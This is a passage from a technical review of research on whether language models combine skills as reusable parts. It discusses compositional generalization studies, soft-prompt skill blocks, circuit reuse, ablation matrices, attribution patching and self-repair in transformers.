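Separate practice was rarely enough in other experiments either. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, small transformers trained only on single functions could not combine them. After training on 30 to 100 combinations, they handled 3,125 new ones almost perfectly while writing out each step. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both.

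There is less agreement about whether the practice must include worked examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had already learned from worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Yuan and colleagues, however, needed no worked examples of pairs. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. A general language model's training data probably includes many nested function calls in computer code, so some of its early attempts at pairs would succeed.

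*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the more optimistic view. In this study, a transformer first learned single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, and then was rewarded only for correct final answers. After this second stage, it solved problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts.

### Longer chains and new structures

A chain of three functions is longer than a chain of two but has the same structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that tests such as f(g(x)) don't separate the ability to repeat a known procedure more times from the ability to arrange known operations in a new way.

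Park and colleagues used Countdown to test these separately. Every solution is an expression with a definite structure. For example, 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested length by giving them puzzles with more numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

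They tested structure by removing A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built from it, such as A/(B + C) + D. The model still learned to use the missing patterns, first the three-number one and then the four-number ones. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. This result is better evidence of recombination than success on a longer chain, because the number of steps stayed within the training range.

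The arrangement of the operations also affected difficulty. The table shows what share of answers with each structure were correct, for four-number solutions whose last operation is a division.

| Structure | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers first | (A + B × C) ÷ D | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers last | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 80% |

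All three structures use three operations, but in the third the model has to write "A ÷" before the complicated part. P(s) lists a skill's parts but not their arrangement, so two skills with the same parts can differ in difficulty. A model that fails on the third structure may well be able to perform every operation in it.

### Training on single steps and on whole procedures

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, represent a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow joins two nodes if the second needs the first one's output. They distinguish three kinds of graph:

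- A chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting items into a list one after another.
- A chain that mixes skills, such as inserting some items and deleting others.
- A graph that splits into branches and later merges their results.

For example, if the list is [1, 2, 3] and positions are counted from 0, inserting 4 at position 2 gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. Deleting the item at position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. He et al. used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, some on single steps and others on whole procedures.

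Training on whole procedures improved both kinds of task. Training on single steps produced only small gains on chains that repeated one skill, and little or none on chains that mixed skills. On branching tasks, the model trained on single steps got nearly all the single steps right, but its accuracy on the whole task fell quickly to almost zero as the problems grew. A small test with software tools showed the same asymmetry between requests that need one tool call and requests that need several.

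Single-step training covered both insertion and deletion, so the share rule predicts full transfer, contrary to this result. The good transfer from whole procedures to single steps is less surprising, partly because every example of a whole procedure gives practice at several steps. The copies trained for the same number of training steps, so they did not get equal practice at each skill.

He and colleagues explain the failure with a bound:

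P(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, as they occur in training. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises over the whole task to how often it arises in single-step training. If situations arise in the same proportions in both, C equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate over 20 steps allows a failure rate of up to 20%.

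The bound gets much worse if the whole task creates situations that single-step training rarely covers. Suppose one kind of list makes up 1 in 1,000 training examples but arises once in every complete procedure. C is then at least 1,000. A model that always mishandles such lists still scores 99.9% on single steps, but it fails every complete procedure. Branching tasks add situations in which several steps are ready at once, which never occur in single-step training. A model can fail in these ways without having an atomic representation, because it could use the same insertion part in both settings but lack practice with the inputs that arise in the whole task.

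### One call and two calls

All these models could write out intermediate results. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) compares doing this with answering directly. Each skill is a soft prompt, here a block of 20 learned vectors placed in the prompt where words would normally go. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model itself. The researchers trained each skill separately, then put two blocks in the same prompt, in the order the model should apply the skills.

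Six of the skills change strings of digits, and six others edit the name or total in a short record. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328. With one call, the model had to give the final answer directly. With two calls, it wrote the result of the first skill, then applied the second skill to that result in a fresh prompt. The table gives average accuracy over pairs of skills.

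| Model | Task | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Digits | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Digits | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Digits | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Digits | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Records | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Records | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Records | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes one training run in which a skill failed even on its own. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. Two calls give the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

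A positive control rules out the simplest explanation, that these models can never apply two digit operations in one call. The digit models could already perform seven operations, including sorting and reversing, before the researchers added any skills, and each new skill was trained alongside six of them. When the new skills were combined with those six, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. Some combinations scored lower, mostly on the 1.5B and 7B models. On the 1.5B model, accuracy fell below 90% in 26 of 108 cases when the original operation came first.

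Unlike the new skills, the known operations were part of the model before it was frozen and had appeared in the new skills' training. To compare the two kinds on the same operation, the researchers trained a new block to reverse digits, which the 1.5B model could already do. When the model's own reversing operation followed a skill, that skill's effect survived in at least 96.9% of outputs, but when the new block followed it, the effect survived in fewer than 20% of outputs in 16 of 18 cases.

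### Swapping one learned block for another

The researchers next tried to train the skills to work in combination. They retrained each digit skill next to frozen blocks for some of the other skills, then replaced each frozen block with one trained independently on the same operation, using a different sample of examples. Every replacement scored at least 90% on its own. The table gives median accuracy for pairs in one call.

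| Partner | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Another block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only the first row, it would be natural to conclude that the skills had become reusable parts. But accuracy on a pair tests only that pair. A skill can score well because it passes on its result in a form that any block for the next operation can use, or because training fitted it to the particular vectors beside it. Suppose B and B′ both swap neighbouring digits. If A passes on its result in a general form, then

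accuracy(A then B′) ≈ accuracy(A then B)

as long as B and B′ work equally well alone. If A has adapted to the vectors in B, the first accuracy can collapse while the second stays high. Interchangeability is therefore a stricter test of a reusable part than accuracy. It also treats a part as a function regardless of how the network implements it, which ablation cannot do.

The test can be too strict to show how the model represents the operation. Two blocks may trigger the same digit-swapping mechanism inside the frozen model in different ways. If they cannot substitute for each other, the blocks are not reusable, but they might still rely on the same mechanism.

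The researchers added the replacement test after seeing their other results. It covers two small models, one training method and two replacements per operation. The drop is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs, but it may not occur with other ways of adding skills. The new reversing block still generalized to some extent, since it combined well with adding 1 to each digit, an operation absent from its training.

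### Why the combinations failed

Combining the skills might well fail if they were atomic, but it can also fail for other reasons, such as where a skill stands in the prompt. The researchers left a gap of 20 empty positions between a single skill and its input, with no second skill in the prompt, and this almost eliminated the skill's effect in 63 of 66 cases.

Position did not fully explain the pairs' low accuracy. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half the prompts. The skills then worked despite such insertions, but the median accuracy for pairs was still only 0.3%. In 25 of 27 pairs, the first skill still worked with a random block of the same length and scale as the second skill, but not with the second skill itself. This contrast was almost as common on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but appeared in only 9 pairs on Gemma-3-1B and 12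 on Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because the random block also disrupted the first skill.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied activations from a prompt where the first skill still worked into the prompt where the two skills failed together. This raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases on the three smaller digit models. In 12 of the 19, the copied activations came from a prompt whose answer already determined the correct answer, so these cases are weak evidence. The other seven used a prompt containing only the first skill, and they suggest that the second skill can sometimes work on the first one's result if that result reaches it intact.

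No single mechanism accounted for the failures. The results come from soft prompts on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with synthetic tasks and no written reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how a much larger model combines skills it learned in ordinary training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies another obstacle, which is that models learning from examples in the prompt have to recognise that a task is a combination and match each basic skill to the right step. The compositionality gap, in which a model can answer each part of a question but not the whole, also does not prove that the model's skills are atomic.

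### An opposing result

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, reported that skills learned as soft prompts combine without joint training. They introduced the method that *When Skills Fail to Compose* later adapted, which adds a block of vectors to the model's vocabulary for each new skill. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained one block to move the last digit to the front and, separately, another to replace even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. Using both blocks together worked much better than giving the model up to 100 examples of each skill in the prompt.

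The two results are closer than they look. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeats the digit experiment and gets average scores of 27% to 49%, a range that includes the original average of about 33%. These averages combine two orders, which Berthon and colleagues had pooled because moving a digit and replacing digits give the same answer whichever comes first. When the orders are scored separately, accuracy is 12.5% to 13.6% with the move first and 44.0% to 89.8% with the replacement first. The same two blocks can therefore look reusable or incompatible depending on their order.

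Berthon and colleagues also tested language skills on Skill-Mix, a benchmark that asks for a short text showing several named skills. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism, in separate blocks. With both blocks in the prompt, the model usually used both forms in one text, as graded by GPT-5. *When Skills Fail to Compose* does not repeat this experiment. The task is also easier in one important respect, because a text can present one argument after the other without either using the other's result. Success therefore shows that the blocks can work in the same prompt, but not that the model can apply one skill to the output of the other.

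Training on combinations helped here too. The digit-replacing skill scored 36% on unseen pairs with a known operation when it was trained only on its own, and 85% when it was trained in combinations of up to three operations. With blocks longer than 20 vectors, accuracy stayed high on familiar combinations but fell on new ones, which suggests that the extra capacity went into fitting the training pairs.

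### New routes learned from pairs

A model trained on pairs can also succeed without any shared parts, because it may learn to compute the answer directly. This could easily happen with one of the digit pairs. The first skill replaces each digit d with 9 − d, and the second replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. Because 9 − d is odd whenever d is even, the combination replaces even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, an operation the model could perform before it learned either skill.

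On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this pair scored 97% and 100% in two of three training runs, while most pairs scored close to zero. The shortcut may explain these high scores, so they are not evidence that the model performed two steps.

Training that repairs failed pairs of skills can do little for other pairs. The researchers retrained the second skill on 256 correct examples for each of several pairs, while also rehearsing it alone. Average accuracy rose to 90.4% on those pairs, but only from 5.7% to 10.4% when a different skill came first. This is consistent with the network learning a direct route for each practised pair or adjusting the particular blocks involved, but not with it learning a second skill that accepts any suitable input.

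If training leaves out a combination of skills, a model cannot have learned that combination directly. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on pairs of functions that had never appeared in the training pairs, and it solved 64% of the new pairs. The model could write out its working, so it most likely applied each basic skill in turn. This is strong evidence that it reused skills across written steps, but it does not show whether the network would use the same parts if it had to answer immediately.

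Changing a part after training would be a more direct test. A researcher could retrain the model so that func_16 does something new, without showing it any combinations, and then check whether its answers to the old pairs change to match. The reasoning is the same as in the John Boyne example, where one edit to a shared lookup would correct both answers.

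## Ablating one task's components and testing the others

Unlike retraining, ablation does not change the trained weights, so it can show which parts a model already relies on for each skill and whether two skills rely on the same parts.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and must continue with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one word from several candidates and copy it, although the texts look different.

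Merullo and colleagues traced each circuit backwards from the answer. To find the attention heads that directly affect the answer, they replaced one head's output with its value on a slightly different input, held the later heads fixed, and measured how much the answer changed. They then looked for the heads that feed those. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) belonged to both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word and "mover" heads copy the chosen word to the output. The circuits differ mainly in how they guide the movers. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in the coloured-objects task three other heads steer them towards the object in the question.

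Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the shared heads, because overlap alone doesn't show that they do the same job in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5% and the mover heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. Adding a fourth head to the intervention, one that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, raised accuracy to 93.7%. The accuracy gain is not surprising, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The change in the mover heads is better evidence that the two tasks share a working component.

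Some pairs of tasks overlap less. The circuit for completing a date range with a later year had 18 components, four of which were also in the coloured-objects circuit and three in the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues did not ablate one task's whole circuit and test the other task. Li and Subramani object that two tasks might share a component because they use the same procedure, or just because every task needs that component. To tell which, researchers need an ablation matrix that covers many tasks, including unrelated ones.

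### Building an ablation matrix

Most recent work fills the matrix in five steps:

1. For each task, write minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. Run the model on both inputs and give every component a score for how much it contributes to the difference in the answers.
3. Keep the highest-scoring components as the task's circuit.
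4. Ablate that circuit while the model performs each of the tasks.
5. Enter each loss of accuracy in the matrix.

The second step would be slow if researchers had to swap every component's activation separately. A model with 24 billion parameters can have 1.3 million MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For neuron i, the score is

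score(i) = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, and L measures how much more weight the model gives to the original input's answer than to the alternative's. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original input and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2. The score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so changing the activation from 3 to 1 should lower L by about 0.4. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and L is sensitive to that difference.

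The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation, which can be badly wrong. If the effect has levelled off at the original activation, the gradient is close to zero even though fully swapping the activation would have a substantial effect. Li and Subramani therefore used two refinements. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) modifies the rules for calculating the gradient so that some quantities, such as the attention weights, are treated as constants.

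### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this procedure to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. The language tasks included making a verb agree with its subject, and the formal reasoning tasks included arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of code.

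For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They ablated these neurons while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, which gives 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs. To ablate a neuron, they gave it the value it would have had on the alternative version of the problem being tested, rather than setting it to zero. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

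| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 46 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The overall within-domain loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives a loss of about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as subtraction in digits and the same subtraction in words. The result for social reasoning is weaker and does not differ statistically significantly from the cross-domain losses.

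Han and colleagues call this organisation modular, but each module corresponds to a domain rather than a single skill. If all 46 skills were atomic, ablating one would leave the others in its domain unharmed, so the losses within domains are evidence against the atomic hypothesis for many of these tasks. They don't show how many parts each skill has, because tasks in one domain might share either several intermediate features or a single mechanism.

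To check whether the pattern might come from the test materials, the researchers repeated the search for neurons on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the others. The model scored 77% on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. Chance was 25%, because the model had to get both versions of a problem right. The neurons for language still overlapped with one another more than with those for other domains, but there was little sign of separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

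This control applies only to the overlap between neurons, since the researchers did not repeat the ablations on GPT-2. It is also limited because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, leaving little internal difference for attribution patching to find. A model that distinguishes the two versions might still group tasks by subject matter.

As a second, more direct control for subject matter, Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the similarity of the prompts alone, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to the meaning of whole sentences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance level, the best of these measures reached 0.39, while neuron overlap reached 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Vocabulary is therefore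 unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A shared format could still explain some of it, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a choice between two outcomes.

### Whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and easy and hard multiple-choice science questions. They built every circuit twice, first from whole attention heads and MLP blocks and then from individual MLP neurons.

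They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured its specificity gap, which is how much more damage a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. They also measured reuse, the share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Attribution method | Mean specificity gap (points) | Median reuse across examples |
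|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

With circuits made of coarse units, models did about as badly on a task after losing another task's circuit as after losing the task's own. The gap between the two was larger under RelP, but almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points each. In the other three models, it was within about a point of zero. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but hardly any neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

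The small number of components explains much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% is about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these were MLP blocks, whatever the task. Any two sets of 20 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 14. In one of the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. The same forced overlap produces high reuse across examples, so the consistency of these coarse circuits is little evidence of how the model does any particular task.

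The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The model may handle each example differently, or it may represent a stable feature through varying combinations of neurons. A third possibility is that the neurons the model uses to find the right name in IOI vary with the names in the sentence, so a search for recurring neurons finds only those that respond to the sentence template. This would explain why ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

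Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B to test whether circuits made of features would do better than circuits made of neurons. If superposition were the main problem, separating the overlapping features might produce circuits that were both specific and consistent. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons. They were only slightly more consistent, with average reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%. The exception was addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features.

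That result is limited to one model and one set of autoencoders. The autoencoders also missed 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer, and the experiment left this remainder in place during ablation. If a shared feature was in the remainder, ablating the dictionary entries would not have removed it.

### Shared cores and the exception of addition

To find which part of a circuit causes the damage when ablated, Li and Subramani split each pair of coarse circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, as in the five-skill example. They used a stricter rule here, keeping only components that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 examples.

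Removing the shared core did the most harm on every task except addition. Most of the exclusive components were not specific to their own task, since removing them hurt other tasks about as much, or more. Addition came closest to the pattern predicted for components that only one skill needs. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

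Addition was the only one of the six tasks with a number as its answer, so the exclusive components might handle numbers in general rather than addition specifically. Testing digit comparison and word addition, as in the five-skill example, could distinguish these possibilities. The 25% loss on other tasks also shows that even these components did more than addition.

It is unclear which parts of the shared core count as general machinery. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Another attended to the items each task was about, such as the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. Its use in all six tasks doesn't show whether it is a reusable part that fetches the relevant items or part of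 the general machinery that P(s) excludes.

### How far the two studies agree

The two studies mostly agree when both use neurons as the unit. Han and colleagues found that ablating neurons damaged related tasks much more than unrelated ones. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were also specific, and only those for the easy and hard science questions overlapped substantially. Han and colleagues did not test whole MLP blocks, but they found that the neurons for different domains were largely separate but concentrated in the same middle and later layers. Ablating a whole block in those layers would therefore remove neurons for several domains together.

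How many neurons a researcher selects also matters. Han and colleagues repeated their ablations on Qwen2.5-32B with four cut-offs.

| Neurons ablated | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

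The smallest set is the most specific by the ratio, but the largest set is the most specific by the difference. Han and colleagues emphasise the ratio, while Li and Subramani's specificity gap is a difference. Neither measure is wrong, but anyone comparing the studies has to use the same one for both.

The two papers also measure specificity differently. Li and Subramani compare a task's own circuit with the circuits of five other tasks. Han and colleagues leave out the effect of ablating a task's neurons on that task itself, and compare the effects on related and unrelated tasks. A network could score well on the second measure and badly on the first if all the tasks in a domain used exactly the same neurons.

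In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) tested two models that handle both images and text on four tasks, including answering questions about images and writing captions. Neurons shared by several tasks were more important than those specific to one, which complicates the idea that the most important neurons are the most specialised. All four tasks used the same images, though, so they may be more like tasks within one of Han and colleagues' domains than tasks from different domains.

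The low reuse across examples remains unexplained. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples, so a neuron could qualify with very high scores on a few examples or moderate scores on many. Their results don't show whether the larger models use the same neurons across examples. Li and Subramani note that the conflict between consistency and specificity might disappear in larger models, which have more room for separate and stable circuits.

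### What minimal pairs hide

A neuron with the same activation on both inputs of a minimal pair gets an attribution score of zero, however much the model needs it, because the first factor in the score is zero. The search can therefore miss components that the model needs for both answers, since it finds only those that distinguish one answer from the other. For example, the model must recognise a sum in both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so the search will not select a neuron that represents "this is addition".

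Some of the pairs that Han and colleagues used clearly have this problem. In one physical task, the question changes from which of two objects is easier to stack to which is harder. Both versions require the same knowledge about bricks and bottles, so the neurons that differ may reverse the answer rather than hold the physical knowledge. Three of the four logic tasks change only whether the question asks for the right or the wrong conclusion.

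The main ablation by Han and colleagues has a second limitation. It sets each neuron to the value it would have on the alternative version of the task being tested, which changes nothing if the neuron has the same value on both versions. A neuron needed for every task could therefore be on the list for one task, and ablating it could still leave performance on the others unharmed.

These blind spots may explain why ablating the language neurons lowered scores on reasoning tasks by only about half a point. The researchers found those neurons with contrasts such as "the key is" and "the keys are". A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural should not change between "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping its value should have no effect. The researchers also calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts its next word, so they could easily have missed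 neurons that interpret earlier words.

Setting the language neurons to zero on Qwen2.5-32B, which also removes activity that both versions share, still lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the second blind spot isn't the full explanation. Reasoning doesn't seem to need the particular neurons that select grammatical forms. In an informal test, the researchers disabled a larger set of language neurons while the model explained how heat affects a rubber band. The answer contained grammatical errors, but its physics remained correct.

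Reasoning may still need some of the model's machinery for language. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers interpret the text and later systems reason about the result. If so, disabling the part that interprets the text should ruin reasoning about any problem stated in words. Since this did not happen, the ablated neurons probably included little of that part.

Researchers could look for the components that close pairs miss by pairing "86 + 15 =" with an unrelated text of the same length. The activation of any neuron that responds to addition would then differ between the two inputs, but so would the activations of many unrelated neurons, which is why researchers prefer close pairs. They could also search by ablation alone.

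### Five attention heads for mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this with attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models. They switched off many random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and fitted the equation

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

The list y contains the measured accuracies, and β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. Each row of the table Φ records which heads were off in one test. The list x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is error. The fitting method sets most of the effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter much. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 tests were enough to find useful candidates among 1,024 heads.

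The researchers then set the five most important heads to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for these heads once with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and once with plain arithmetic. The losses, in percentage points, form a small ablation matrix.

| Task used to find the heads | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on arithmetic | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
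| Arithmetic | 37.2 | 67.2 | 0.2 |

The word problems and the plain sums depend on some of the same heads. Two heads accounted for most of the effect on GSM8K, and earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They may be a shared part that reads the numbers, like {read digits} in the five-skill example.

The search also found heads that many tasks depend on, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. Removing one from an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, and the model often repeated itself or produced nonsense. They filtered out these heads before choosing the five for each task. This is a reasonable way to exclude general-purpose heads, but the small losses on general benchmarks therefore apply only to the heads that remained, not to everything mathematics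 depends on.

In the two smallest Llama models, the method found heads that several knowledge tests shared. Ablating just one of them reduced performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on a test of hazardous knowledge to about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Performance on other benchmarks did not change. The head may support a particular type of multiple-choice question rather than any of the subjects, so tests can share a component because their questions have a similar format.

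### Damage that any ablation would do

As a control for general damage, Li and Subramani remove a random set of the same size as the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / original accuracy

A value of zero means that the circuit mattered no more than a random set. The average for the coarse circuits was 0.56 under EAP-IG and 0.11 under RelP. For neurons, it was about 0.5 under both methods. The coarse EAP-IG circuits therefore mattered much more than random sets, even though they had almost no specificity. Tests on other tasks are needed to show which tasks a circuit's components are important for, because a comparison with random sets can only show that they are important.

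It is sometimes impossible to match a circuit with a random set of the same size. If a circuit contains 20 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, only six others are available for the random set. Differences in circuit size between tasks can also distort the specificity gap. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for the multiple-choice colour task had about 6,900 neurons, and the one for hard science questions had about 170. Ablating the larger circuit does more general damage, regardless of which neurons each contains. This could exaggerate the specificity of large circuits and hide the specificity of small ones. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the same number of neurons for every task. They do not report ablating random neurons, but the small losses across domains provide a similar check by showing that removing this many important neurons does not usually harm performance on a task.

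The location of the ablated set matters as well as its size. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared each chosen set of heads with ten random sets from the same layers. The table shows losses in percentage points from ablating five heads in models with about a billion active parameters. The sequence task was to continue lists such as the days of the week.

| Task | Model | Loss from chosen heads | Average loss from random heads |
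|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Pythia 1B | 69 | 0 |
| IOI | OLMoE 1B-7B | 18 | 0.5 |
| Sequences | Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| Sequences | OLMo 1B | 81 | 57.5 |

The 81-point loss in the table is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because ablating random heads in the same layer caused a loss of 57.5 points. Those heads were in the first layer, where almost any damage disrupts the processing of the input. The results for random heads also varied widely. For sequences in Pythia, their standard deviation was 29.5 points, so comparison with a single random set could have made the chosen heads look either vital or irrelevant.

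Depth can also make changes to one task's neurons harm another task, but not the reverse. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened neurons instead of removing them. Multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 reduced the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 points, but strengthening poetry neurons in layer 21 did not affect arithmetic. This difference comes from the neurons' depth, not from arithmetic being part of writing poetry. Changes in layer 8 affect all later computation, while the arithmetic is already finished by layer 21.

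A similar imbalance in an ablation matrix could therefore be mistaken for evidence that one skill contains another when the circuits are only at different depths. Depth doesn't explain the language results in Han and colleagues' study. Only the language neurons had a substantial presence in early layers, yet ablating them did the least damage to other domains.

### Redundant parts and self-repair

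Ablation can also understate how much a task depends on a part of the model. If two parts can do the same job, removing either one may leave performance unchanged, so each looks unnecessary. In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. A task may therefore use the ablated part even if the matching cell in the matrix is close to zero.

Ablating one group of heads at a time can hide a group's contribution, as Xu's results for IOI in Pythia 1B show. Removing five mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would have lowered accuracy by 26 points, but the drop was 53, and the model began to score the wrong name above the right one. The mover heads' contribution was apparent only when the inhibition heads were also removed.

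Xu describes these later heads as a redundant pathway alongside a group of early heads that attend to the previous token. That description is less convincing, because performance fell by 82 points when the early group alone was removed. If either pathway could do the task without the other, removing one should have had little effect. The two groups may instead perform successive steps that the model must combine. The experiment also doesn't show whether the mover heads always contribute or become more active when the inhibition heads are removed.

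To tell the difference, a researcher can record the later components' activations before and after the ablation. If they change in a way that restores the answer, the model has repaired itself. The researcher can then repeat the ablation while holding those components at their original values. The path-tracing method that Merullo and colleagues used holds attention heads fixed but lets the MLP blocks change, so it prevents only some kinds of self-repair.

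Redundancy is a particular problem for large searches. Attribution patching scores components one at a time, and the equation Bair and colleagues fitted treats any interaction between heads as error. Both methods could miss two heads if each can fully compensate for the loss of the other.

### Unnatural activation values

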